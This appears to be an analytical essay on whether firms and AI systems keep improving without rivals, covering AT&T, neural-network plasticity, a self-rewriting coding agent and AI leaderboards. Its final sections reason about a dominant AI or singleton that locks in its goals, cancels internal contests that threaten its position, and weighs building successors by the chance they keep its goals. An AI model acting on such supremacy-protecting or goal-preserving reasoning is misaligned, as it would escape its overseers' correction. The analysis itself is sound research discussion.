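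A firm can keep improving for decades without serious rivals. AT&T had little fear of losing customers to a new product, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs, including research, so it could work on problems that would take twenty years to pay off.

AT&T was slow to use some inventions. Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, had a working telephone answering machine by 1934. Managers stopped the work, and the historian Mark Clark found in the company's papers that they feared people would make fewer calls if the calls might be recorded. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, but AT&T began replacing its operators with such machines only around 1919 and finished in 1978. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute much of the delay to the many other parts of the business that AT&T had built around manual switching. A rival might have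 moved sooner, but it could also have left small towns, where automatic switching was least profitable, until last.

In 1949 the American government sued AT&T for shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T stayed whole, but it had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents without charge, including the many unrelated to telephones.

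Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold others back. They paired Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies that the decree did not affect, and counted how often later inventors cited each group in their own patents. If Bell's patents drew more citations than their matches only after 1956, the decree was the likely reason.

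In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues found that the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17 per cent, and that most of the increase came from young and small companies. The gain lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications. Telecommunications firms could also use Bell's designs, but AT&T's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric, so a newcomer with a better switch still had almost nobody to sell it to.

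The 17 per cent is harder to interpret because the decree gave small electronics companies free use of Bell's patents and also assured them that Bell would never enter their market. Some of the new work may have come from that assurance. Citations are also an indirect measure, because a much-cited patent may lead to many small variations and no important product.

In 1984 a second antitrust case broke up the Bell System. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later compared telecommunications with other fields and found that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by about 19 per cent, mainly because of companies with no connection to Bell. Digital equipment was transforming telephone networks in the same years, which may explain some of the increase. But the 1956 decree had produced no such increase in telecommunications, and this one came after outsiders gained a chance to sell.

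Bell's history counts against the claim that improvement stops without replacement, though it also suggests that a monopoly leaves undone much of what outsiders would have done. The main confounder is that AT&T dominated one industry in an economy full of other inventors. It hired researchers from universities, and they read what other laboratories published and used materials that others had developed. The transistor depended on very pure germanium and silicon, which researchers at Purdue University, the chemical company DuPont and elsewhere had learned to make for wartime radar.

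## AI systems: replaced by new ones or improved in place?

AT&T replaced nearly all of its switchboards during the twentieth century but remained the same company. We could say its telephone service was replaced or improved in place, depending on whether we look at the switchboards or the company. The same ambiguity applies to AI systems, because they have several layers and developers replace some far more often than others.

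An AI system is built around a neural network, a program made of many simple units. The network's weights are numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, and training adjusts them until they store what the network has learned. The system often also includes agent code, ordinary software that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor. A series of successive models sold under one name, such as GPT or Claude, is a model line.

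| Unit | Improved in place | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the same network further | The developer trains a new network from scratch |
| Agent code | Someone edits the program, possibly the agent itself | A different program takes over |
| Model line | A better model comes out under the same name | Customers move to another line |
| Developer | The company brings out a better model | A rival takes its customers |

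A developer that replaces its own model with a better one has made an own-product improvement, as a phone maker does when it releases a new phone. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of developers' announcements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 as its new top model on 9 November 2026, priced it a fifth below Fable 5.1, and promised not to retire it for at least a year. A monopolist would be slow to release a better, cheaper product that takes sales from its old one, but Anthropic had rivals in Google and OpenAI, which released five new models between them in the following nine days.

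Counting products can also mislead. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on the same day, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology.

### When developers start again

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how developers build a model. They first pretrain a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. They then use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to draw out what the pretrained network (the base model) can do. A developer that wants a better product can repeat the later training on an existing base model or pretrain a new one. Users can't tell which it did from the release's version number.

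OpenAI's post gives each model's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models less than 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a model at 0.8 gives it about 45 per cent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The total fall over the slow period was roughly 0.08, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. This suggests that the base models OpenAI trained between GPT-4 and the end of 2025 were hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4. Mowshowitz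 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the figures the same way.

Yet OpenAI's products improved a great deal in those years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The top models in that period were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models of other kinds gained only 6 points a year, so much of the progress came from further training and from letting models work on problems for longer. OpenAI may still have pretrained new networks during the three years when its figures were flat, because a new pretraining run can aim at a cheaper model instead of a better one.

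The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and says which models share a base. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later it released R1, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the same base. Updates in March and May 2025 also used that base, and V3.2, released that December, came from further training of the same weights.

| DeepSeek model | Release | Epoch score |
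|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 137.1 |
| R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 |

DeepSeek repeatedly modified one set of weights, raising its score by more than 13 points in under a year, nearly as fast as the world's best models were improving. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took only about 5 per cent more computation to train than the May version of R1. V4-Pro took more than twice as much as V3.2, as one would expect if DeepSeek pretrained a new base for V4. The new base raised the score by less than 3 points at first, but a smaller V4 model reached 154.4 by the end of July 2026. DeepSeek could also learn from what other developers published, so not all of its gains came from its own work.

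Once a model is on sale, its weights normally stay fixed, so it doesn't improve with practice as a bakery's staff do. It can still take notes or reread its earlier attempts. To test whether models can learn this way, Epoch AI had them repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and found little evidence that they learned from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

However, models can help build their successors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. But the company attributes the faster progress of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

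### Networks that stop learning

Developers could in principle keep training the same network forever, but the usual way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that standard networks gradually lose plasticity, meaning that they learn new tasks less well after long training on changing tasks.

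Their first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, and there are about half a million possible pairs. On the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, one of the simplest kinds. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

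In the next experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five categories of picture and added five more at a time until it had 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. At first the old network did better, because its earlier learning helped. After 40 categories it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Age was the only important difference between the networks, so this is better evidence for the ageing claim than anything in company records, where old and new firms always differ in money, customers or task as well.

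Networks can deteriorate even when their surroundings stay the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on an unchanging surface. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, hardly responding to anything, so the large network was working like a small one.

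The remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training that also resets a tiny share of the network's units at every step, choosing the least used and giving them random values like those they had at the start. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 500 units has one unit reset every 20 steps. With this change, the picture networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran. In the experiment with 100 categories, the gap between old and new networks disappeared.

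Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a random element. Their results are a little less clear-cut, since a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, kept a network improving for at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. But the penalty was not enough in the experiment with 100 categories, where the network that fell behind already had one. Whether or not randomness is necessary, a network can avoid this kind of ageing by replacing a few of its parts at a time, without a rival or successor taking its place.

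These networks were tiny compared with commercial language models, which were already too expensive to train many times. In 2025 Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and two colleagues compared resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked in more settings, including networks with layer normalisation, a standard component of language models.

In the same year, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a small language model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same further training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. Its weights had become more sensitive to any change, so further training did more damage to its existing abilities. If this also happens in large models, pretraining one for too long makes it harder to adapt. But DeepSeek's year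 of successful retraining suggests that the effect isn't large enough to stop developers from improving a model in place for a long time.

### Whether networks rot like code

Before these experiments, people argued about ageing in AI by comparing it with software. Robin Hanson holds that adapting a system makes it fragile and harder to adapt again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire replied in 2015, in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, that widely used software contradicts this. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of the Linux operating system for one type of personal computer. More than 14,000 programmers have since contributed to its 20 million lines, and it now runs much of the internet and every Android phone.

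Lemire attributed this to modularity. If a phone loses its sound, the fault probably lies in the few thousand lines of code that control the sound chip, and a programmer can ignore the rest. As a test of whether changes damage software, he proposed checking whether heavily developed programs such as Linux age faster than programs that people rarely touch. He believed the opposite was true. He expected an old AI to be better at most things than a young one.

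In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson separates a system's content from its architecture. Programmers can add or change content without disturbing the rest, but the more content they fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. In his view, Linux has lasted because its architecture suits a stable problem. When a new environment calls for a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again. In a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still argued that large codebases inevitably rot.

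Lemire's examples are all software that survived, so they show that software can avoid rot but not how often it does. Hanson's distinction could make his claim impossible to refute, since he can say of any long-lived program that its architecture never needed to change.

One reader of Overcoming Bias argued that neural networks would not rot. Nearly every half-finished change to a program's code breaks the program, so programmers find it hard to turn an old program gradually into a new one. Training changes a network in very small steps, and nearly every version along the way still works, so the network can build on what it has already learned when it learns a new task. Someone on Hanson's side replied that networks have less architecture than code but still have some, and that if networks ever design systems of their own, those systems should rot as human designs do.

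Dohare and colleagues' results count against the claim that networks don't rot. But dormant units differ from what Hanson described, because a reset that takes little compute can revive them without a redesign of the network. The greater sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found is closer to his idea of fragility, though it came from more training of the same kind rather than from a series of adaptations to new circumstances. Nobody yet seems to have shown that networks develop the problem Hanson has in mind, in which old adaptations become so entangled that new ones break them.

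### An agent that rewrites its own code

Agent code is ordinary software, so Hanson's argument applies to it directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

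The run began with one simple agent that could issue commands to a computer and edit files. The agent's model never changed, and the agent could alter only the code around that model. The run had 80 rounds of four steps each.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score improves a version's chances and having many offspring reduces them, but every version keeps some chance.
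2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new version tries 10 problems, and up to 200 if it does well.
4. The new version joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and also ran versions with one part missing. Each score is the percentage of problems that the best agent solved.

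| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best version so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The system without an archive was a single line of descent, and it gained almost nothing. The system that always built on its best version was also close to a single line, except that it could go back after a bad change, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full gain on both tests. Most of the archive's value may therefore lie in undoing mistakes rather than in maintaining a population. A careful company can also undo mistakes by keeping its old procedures on file.

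The remaining third of the gain came from trying less promising versions. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the final agent had scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on the highest-scoring version would have abandoned them. When the starting agent made every change, the system still achieved about three-fifths of the full gain before progress slowed. The other two-fifths depended on the agent becoming a better programmer and so better at improving itself.

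If the SWE-bench scores rest on 200 problems each, chance could easily move them by three or four points. The failure without an archive is too large for chance to explain, but the 10-point gap between the full system and the one that always backed the leader is less certain. On Polyglot, those two systems differ by 4 problems out of 50. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7 per cent with little variation, but they report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. Picking the best of many agents by their scores on a few problems also inflates the winner's score. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot problems but 30.7 per cent on the full set.

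Zhang and colleagues then put different models inside the starting agent and the best evolved one.

| Test and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
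| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. They do on SWE-bench, where a newer model didn't help until the agent code had improved. On Polyglot, the improvements added only about one point when the agent used a Claude model. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score by 18 points, a larger gain than 80 rounds of rewriting the code had produced. Whether to replace the model or improve the code around it seems to depend on which one is limiting the system.

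The experiment provides little evidence about rot. Of the new versions, 51 per cent kept the basic ability to edit code. Hanson would presumably expect that share to fall in longer lines of descent, but the published average doesn't show whether it did. The experiment also ran for only 80 rounds over two weeks, a short time in the life of a program.

Unlike a market, the archive never forces a weak version to be shut down, and a single program controls all the versions and sets the rules by which they compete. In 2025 the agent could not change those rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that this brought gains in several fields.

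*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by how well its descendants perform, because a version that programs well doesn't always produce descendants that do. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, instead of relying on a population of versions. So far the evidence that these systems improve on the Darwin Gödel Machine comes mainly from the teams that built them, and independent replications are scarce.

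### Who leads, and for how long

Epoch AI's index also shows how often one model displaces another at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

The count of times the lead "changed hands" includes developers beating their own records. Epoch's September 2026 table also lists 17 steps, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The lead passed from one developer to another in only nine of them, and in the other eight OpenAI replaced one of its own models.

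| Developer in the lead | Period | Days | Record models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February – April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April – June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June – September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – March 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March – April 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
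| OpenAI | April – November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November – December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 – June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | from June 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5 |

The frontier looks extremely unstable when measured by model, but OpenAI held the record for 86 per cent of the time up to June 2026, and regained it within three months each of the four times it lost it before then. Some of the leads are also too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Epoch's July edition put Claude Fable 5 slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro rather than ahead of it.

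The best score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Of those points, 19 came from developers beating another developer's record, and 17 came from OpenAI beating its own. Under the census formulas, displacement would account for a little over half of the progress, although all three developers survived and kept improving their own models.

New companies have played only a small part in this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it still counted as an entrant under the five-year rule when it took the lead twice in 2024, but no longer counted as one in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, came within 0.6 points of the record with Grok 4 in July 2025. Every record holder since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

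Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index, so this score may not be exactly comparable with earlier ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 also took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, published by the firm Artificial Analysis.

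The same table allows a crude test of how much the rivalry mattered. The best score in June 2026 was 162.5, and it would have been the same without OpenAI's models and 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro's score) with only OpenAI's models. By this arithmetic, no single developer was necessary for AI to reach about that level.

But the arithmetic assumes that each developer would have released the same models on the same dates if the others had not existed. The example of the bakery that planned to adopt the new method in autumn has the same problem, but it is probably worse here. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored higher than o1-mini only four months after OpenAI had shown what reasoning models could do. Developers may also release models sooner because of one another. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026.

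## What follows for a single dominant AI

Every leading AI developer has had rivals close behind it, so nobody has seen how an AI system develops without rivals. In 2008 Robin Hanson doubted that one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. Sceptics can draw another argument from his later work on decay. Even if one project did pull ahead, an AI that had beaten all its rivals might eventually stop improving, because nothing could replace it.

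### Hanson's two kinds of system

Hanson made this argument about governments in *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He sorts systems by whether they keep innovating or decay.

| Keep innovating | Decay |
|---|---|
| Whole biospheres | Individual organisms, and most species adapted to stable surroundings |
| Industries with many different firms | Individual firms, and industries with very few firms or heavy regulation |
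| | Empires |
| | Large software systems and bodies of law |

He asks which column a world government would belong in, and leaves the question open. He suspects that something like a world government is already forming without any treaty, because officials and experts in different countries increasingly agree about medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, and are reluctant to do things differently from the others.

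His evidence that firms decay is thin. He accepts that a firm's chance of dying doesn't rise with age and relies on a finding that older firms grow more slowly. But a firm may grow slowly because it has already won most of the customers it can reach. In December 2023 he added better evidence, a study of several hundred premodern states by Marten Scheffer and three colleagues. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. Frail states die first, which should have pulled the average risk down, so the rise suggests that individual states weakened. But these states had armed neighbours, and a state with no neighbours might weaken just as fast and last much longer.

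Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. Each time a system adapts, it adds changes that later changes depend on, so adapting gets harder.
2. A system can slow this process from inside but can't stop it.
3. Populations escape the problem, because new members start without the old members' tangles and displace them.
4. A dominant AI is a single system, and no rival can displace it.

If all four premises are true, a dominant AI will eventually stop improving, however capable it has become. The second premise looks doubtful because, in experiments, resetting a few units at a time kept small neural networks learning. However, dormant units are probably easier to fix than entanglement.

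The fourth premise is true by definition, but even in Hanson's scheme, a system doesn't decay merely because it has no outside rivals. The Earth's biosphere and the world economy have none either, and both have kept improving because species and firms inside them die and others take their place. Whether a system decays depends on whether its parts can fail and be replaced by better ones. A dominant AI could in principle be like a biosphere or like an ageing organism.

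Hanson also gives an example of renewal from within. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had lawyers restructure and simplify Roman law, and more than a thousand years later Napoleon adapted the simplified code. No competitor forced Justinian to do this, although Napoleon's version spread across Europe by conquest. Hanson ends by asking whether it would be enough to keep a global system simple and modular, so that few of its parts depend on one another.

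### Problems nobody foresaw

Another reason to expect populations to do better is that even a learner that never decays may meet a situation unlike anything it has learned from. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each possible outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. A gambler faces risk, while someone estimating the chance of the wheel being invented, before anyone had thought of a wheel, would have faced uncertainty.

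In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that AI research neglects this second kind. Developers usually collect a set of problems, add the variations they expect to matter, train one system until it solves them and release it into a changing world. Lehman and colleagues call this anticipate-and-train. Evolution, markets and science work mostly by diversify-and-filter, in which many different attempts run at once and those that can't cope are eliminated. Zebra mussels, for example, evolved in Europe, but after reaching the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s, they spread quickly and outcompeted native species.

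Preparing for expected problems can make unexpected ones worse. An airliner that carries exactly enough fuel for its route costs slightly less to fly on normal days, but is in serious trouble if its destination airport closes. Lehman and colleagues think training an AI system has a similar effect, because it rewards the system for acting as if its training conditions were the only ones it will face.

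They attribute evolution's success in coping with the unforeseen to four conditions: lineages must persist for very long periods, they keep diversifying, each one's adaptations create new problems for the others, and any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns. An AI with no rivals would seem to lack at least the third. But much of what organisms have to cope with is other organisms, so an AI that controlled its surroundings would remove many sources of surprise by removing its rivals. It would still have to deal with nature and the unintended results of its own actions.

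Examples such as the zebra mussel also make evolution look more successful than it is. Most species that people carry to a new place fail to establish themselves, and nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct. Diversify-and-filter protects the population by letting most of its members fail. Lehman and colleagues don't discuss a dominant AI, and they say that nothing prevents machine learning from adopting the same method. Their argument therefore counts against a dominant AI that relies on a single design, but it doesn't show that a dominant AI would have to rely on one.

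### Copies that don't age

Some researchers think a dominant AI could last almost indefinitely without decaying. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a powerful enough machine could be a singleton. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and inefficient just because large human bureaucracies often are, and he thought a singleton might be perpetually stable.

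In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, unless a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent opponent intervened. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Part of the reason for this stability is that computers can store information with almost no loss. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its goals, and each binary digit has a one in a million chance of flipping before the next check. If the system always restores the version that two copies agree on, the chance of an uncorrected error in any given digit is about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

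Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that human societies change their values partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AGI systems don't have to die, and they could be reset to an earlier state if their goals drift.

Being able to copy itself accurately would free an AI from an obstacle that firms face, since a company can't do this. But it doesn't answer Hanson, because a perfect copy of a tangled program is just as tangled. Going back to a version from before the program became tangled would help, but the system would also lose what it had learned since.

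If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it could leave that file unchanged while changing everything else. But in today's neural networks, the same weights hold both the knowledge and whatever goals the network has, and nobody knows how to separate them cleanly. Resetting the weights to an earlier version would undo any drift in the AI's goals, but it would also erase what the AI had learned since then, and teaching the earlier version the same things might cause the drift again.

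Even a separate file of goals would refer to the world as it was when somebody wrote it. Suppose a bakery's founder leaves instructions to make as much good bread as possible, together with a perfect copy of himself to settle disputes. The bakery can replace its ovens, flour and staff for a thousand years and still follow his instructions. But if its customers switch to rice, it will get better at making something that nobody buys. Whether it has then failed depends on whether we judge it by the founder's goal or, as Hanson does, by how well it suits its surroundings.

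Faithful copying conflicts with adaptation only over the parts that stay fixed. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, which has hardly changed in billions of years, yet they have evolved into forms as different as bacteria and whales. How much a dominant AI would lose by freezing its goals depends on how often adapting well would mean changing them.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on long-term risks, used the argument that lock-in is possible in his case that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named it as one of the weakest parts of that case and noted that Hanson had criticised him for it.

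### Selecting among its own variants

A dominant AI might get the benefits of a population by maintaining one inside itself. Bostrom suggested that a machine singleton could use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. Hanson partly agrees. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he observes that large organisations often use competition among their own units, and that a competent government with the right goals could adapt far better than today's societies. The Darwin Gödel Machine maintained an internal population on a small scale by keeping an archive of its versions.

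A dominant AI would probably have plenty of copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from human level to superintelligence (ASI), estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies for every one they can run today.

The harder part is judging which variant is best. Suppose the variants' true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the AI keeps the one with the best score on some test. Its expected gain is

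*r × i × σ*,

where *i* is how far above average the best score typically falls, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between score and true quality. With 1,000 variants *i* is about 3.2, and with two it is about 0.56. If the correlation is only 0.1, picking the best of 1,000 gains 0.32σ, which is less than picking the better of two with a perfect test. An AI that could make a billion variants but judge them only badly would gain little from having so many.

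For some purposes the world provides a good test, such as whether a chip runs faster or a mathematical proof is valid. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the results, but it couldn't change the rules that decided who had won. Those games are also closed worlds whose rules don't change unexpectedly.

Some choices can't be tested quickly, such as which line of research will pay off in fifty years. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. In their view, a system that improves itself quickly needs equally quick and reliable feedback, which nobody yet knows how to provide, and without it the process might stall or degenerate. Physical experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think.

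Control over the economy could make the problem worse. A supermarket learns from what customers choose to spend, which it can't dictate. An AI that set all prices and incomes would lose that information, much as Soviet planners did. It could recover the information by letting people buy and sell freely, but it would then have to accept the results when they went against its plans.

Internal competition is also controlled by whoever organises it. Assadi distinguishes competition that somebody sets up for a purpose from competition that nobody planned, and only the first kind could exist inside a dominant AI. If the likely winner of a contest threatened the AI's position, the AI could cancel the contest, as AT&T's managers shelved the answering machine. Selection would then improve tools, factories and research methods, but would hardly affect the part of the AI that chooses between them, which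 may be the part of an old system that most needs replacing.

The variants would also have to differ in ways that matter. Suppose an unforeseen event has a 10 per cent chance of defeating each of 100 variants. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. But if they come from the same training run and share a flaw that has a 5 per cent chance of defeating them all, the chance that all fail is at least 5 per cent, however many variants there are. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialising. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from parallel work, and it is an open question whether copies of one model gain anything else from being in a group.

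### Building a successor

A dominant AI would have no owners or old product lines to protect from cannibalisation. It might also be extremely patient, and a permanent monopolist values a breakthrough more than an outsider does if it is patient enough. On this reasoning, an AI with no rivals would have a stronger motive to improve itself than any company has had.

But it would have something else to protect, namely its goals. If it builds a more capable successor that turns out to want something different, it has created the rival that it otherwise would not have. Let *g* be the factor by which a successor with the right goals would achieve more than the present system, *p* the chance that the successor does share those goals, and *d* the chance that a rival will displace the present system if it stays as it is. If a successor with the wrong goals is worth nothing to the present system, building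 one pays only if

*p > (1 − d) / g*.

An AI with no rivals should build a successor that would achieve 20 per cent more only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the successor would keep its goals. An AI with an even chance of being displaced needs to be only 42 per cent sure. This is a version of Arrow's replacement effect. Even an AI without rivals should attempt a tenfold improvement if it is more than 10 per cent sure that its goals would survive, but the largest changes are presumably also the most likely to disturb those goals.

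The risk also grows with each succession. If each successor has a 99 per cent chance of inheriting the right goals, the chance that those goals survive 100 successions is only 37 per cent. An AI concerned with the distant future would have to account for the risk from every future succession.

A dominant AI could reduce the risk by testing each successor thoroughly before handing over control, but it would be judging a mind more capable than its own. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was supposed to avoid this problem by relying on proof. Genewein and colleagues point out that it would need complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove. They mention more modest methods, such as proving that a small, critical piece of software does what it should.

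A dominant AI would at least have time to check a successor. A company that spends ten years checking a new product may lose its market to a competitor, but an AI with no competitors could spend a thousand. The successor problem therefore seems more likely to slow the AI's improvement than to stop it, unless no amount of checking would be enough.

Much improvement does not require a successor. An AI can write better software, design better instruments and record what it discovers while its own design stays the same. Humans have gained most of their recent abilities this way, with brains that have hardly changed. If there is a limit to what one fixed mind can do with better tools and more recorded knowledge, nobody knows where it is.

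### Stopping and being slow

Even if Hanson is right about whether one system can keep improving forever, his argument doesn't show that the improvement would be slow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* and Hanson's 2008 posts give reasons to expect slow growth, mainly that the easy improvements run out, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out what would be required for singular growth, the fastest kind, in which a system's intelligence *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *dA/dt* is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. If *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, the growth rate itself keeps rising, but *A* is still finite on every future date. The same is true of *A* log *A* log log *A*, and so on along the series. Singular growth has to be at least slightly faster than all of these.

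Singular growth depends more on shortening the time between generations than on making each generation's gain larger. If every AI takes a year to build the next, there will be only ten generations in ten years, however large the gains. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's Intel example, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Nobody can tell from current measurements whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole curve and measurements cover only a short stretch of it.

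Growth can be very fast without being singular, meaning that it never becomes infinite. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in the first month, and its growth rate then rose by ten percentage points each month. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value. Hanson would be right about an AI that grew this way, then decayed and never improved again.

A system that changes itself quickly might also reach the limit sooner, because in Hanson's account entanglement comes from the number of adaptations rather than the passage of time. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds of changes in two weeks, which would take 80 years for a company that reorganised itself once a year. If decay sets in after some number of changes, a dominant AI could grow very quickly for a short time and then decline for a very long time.

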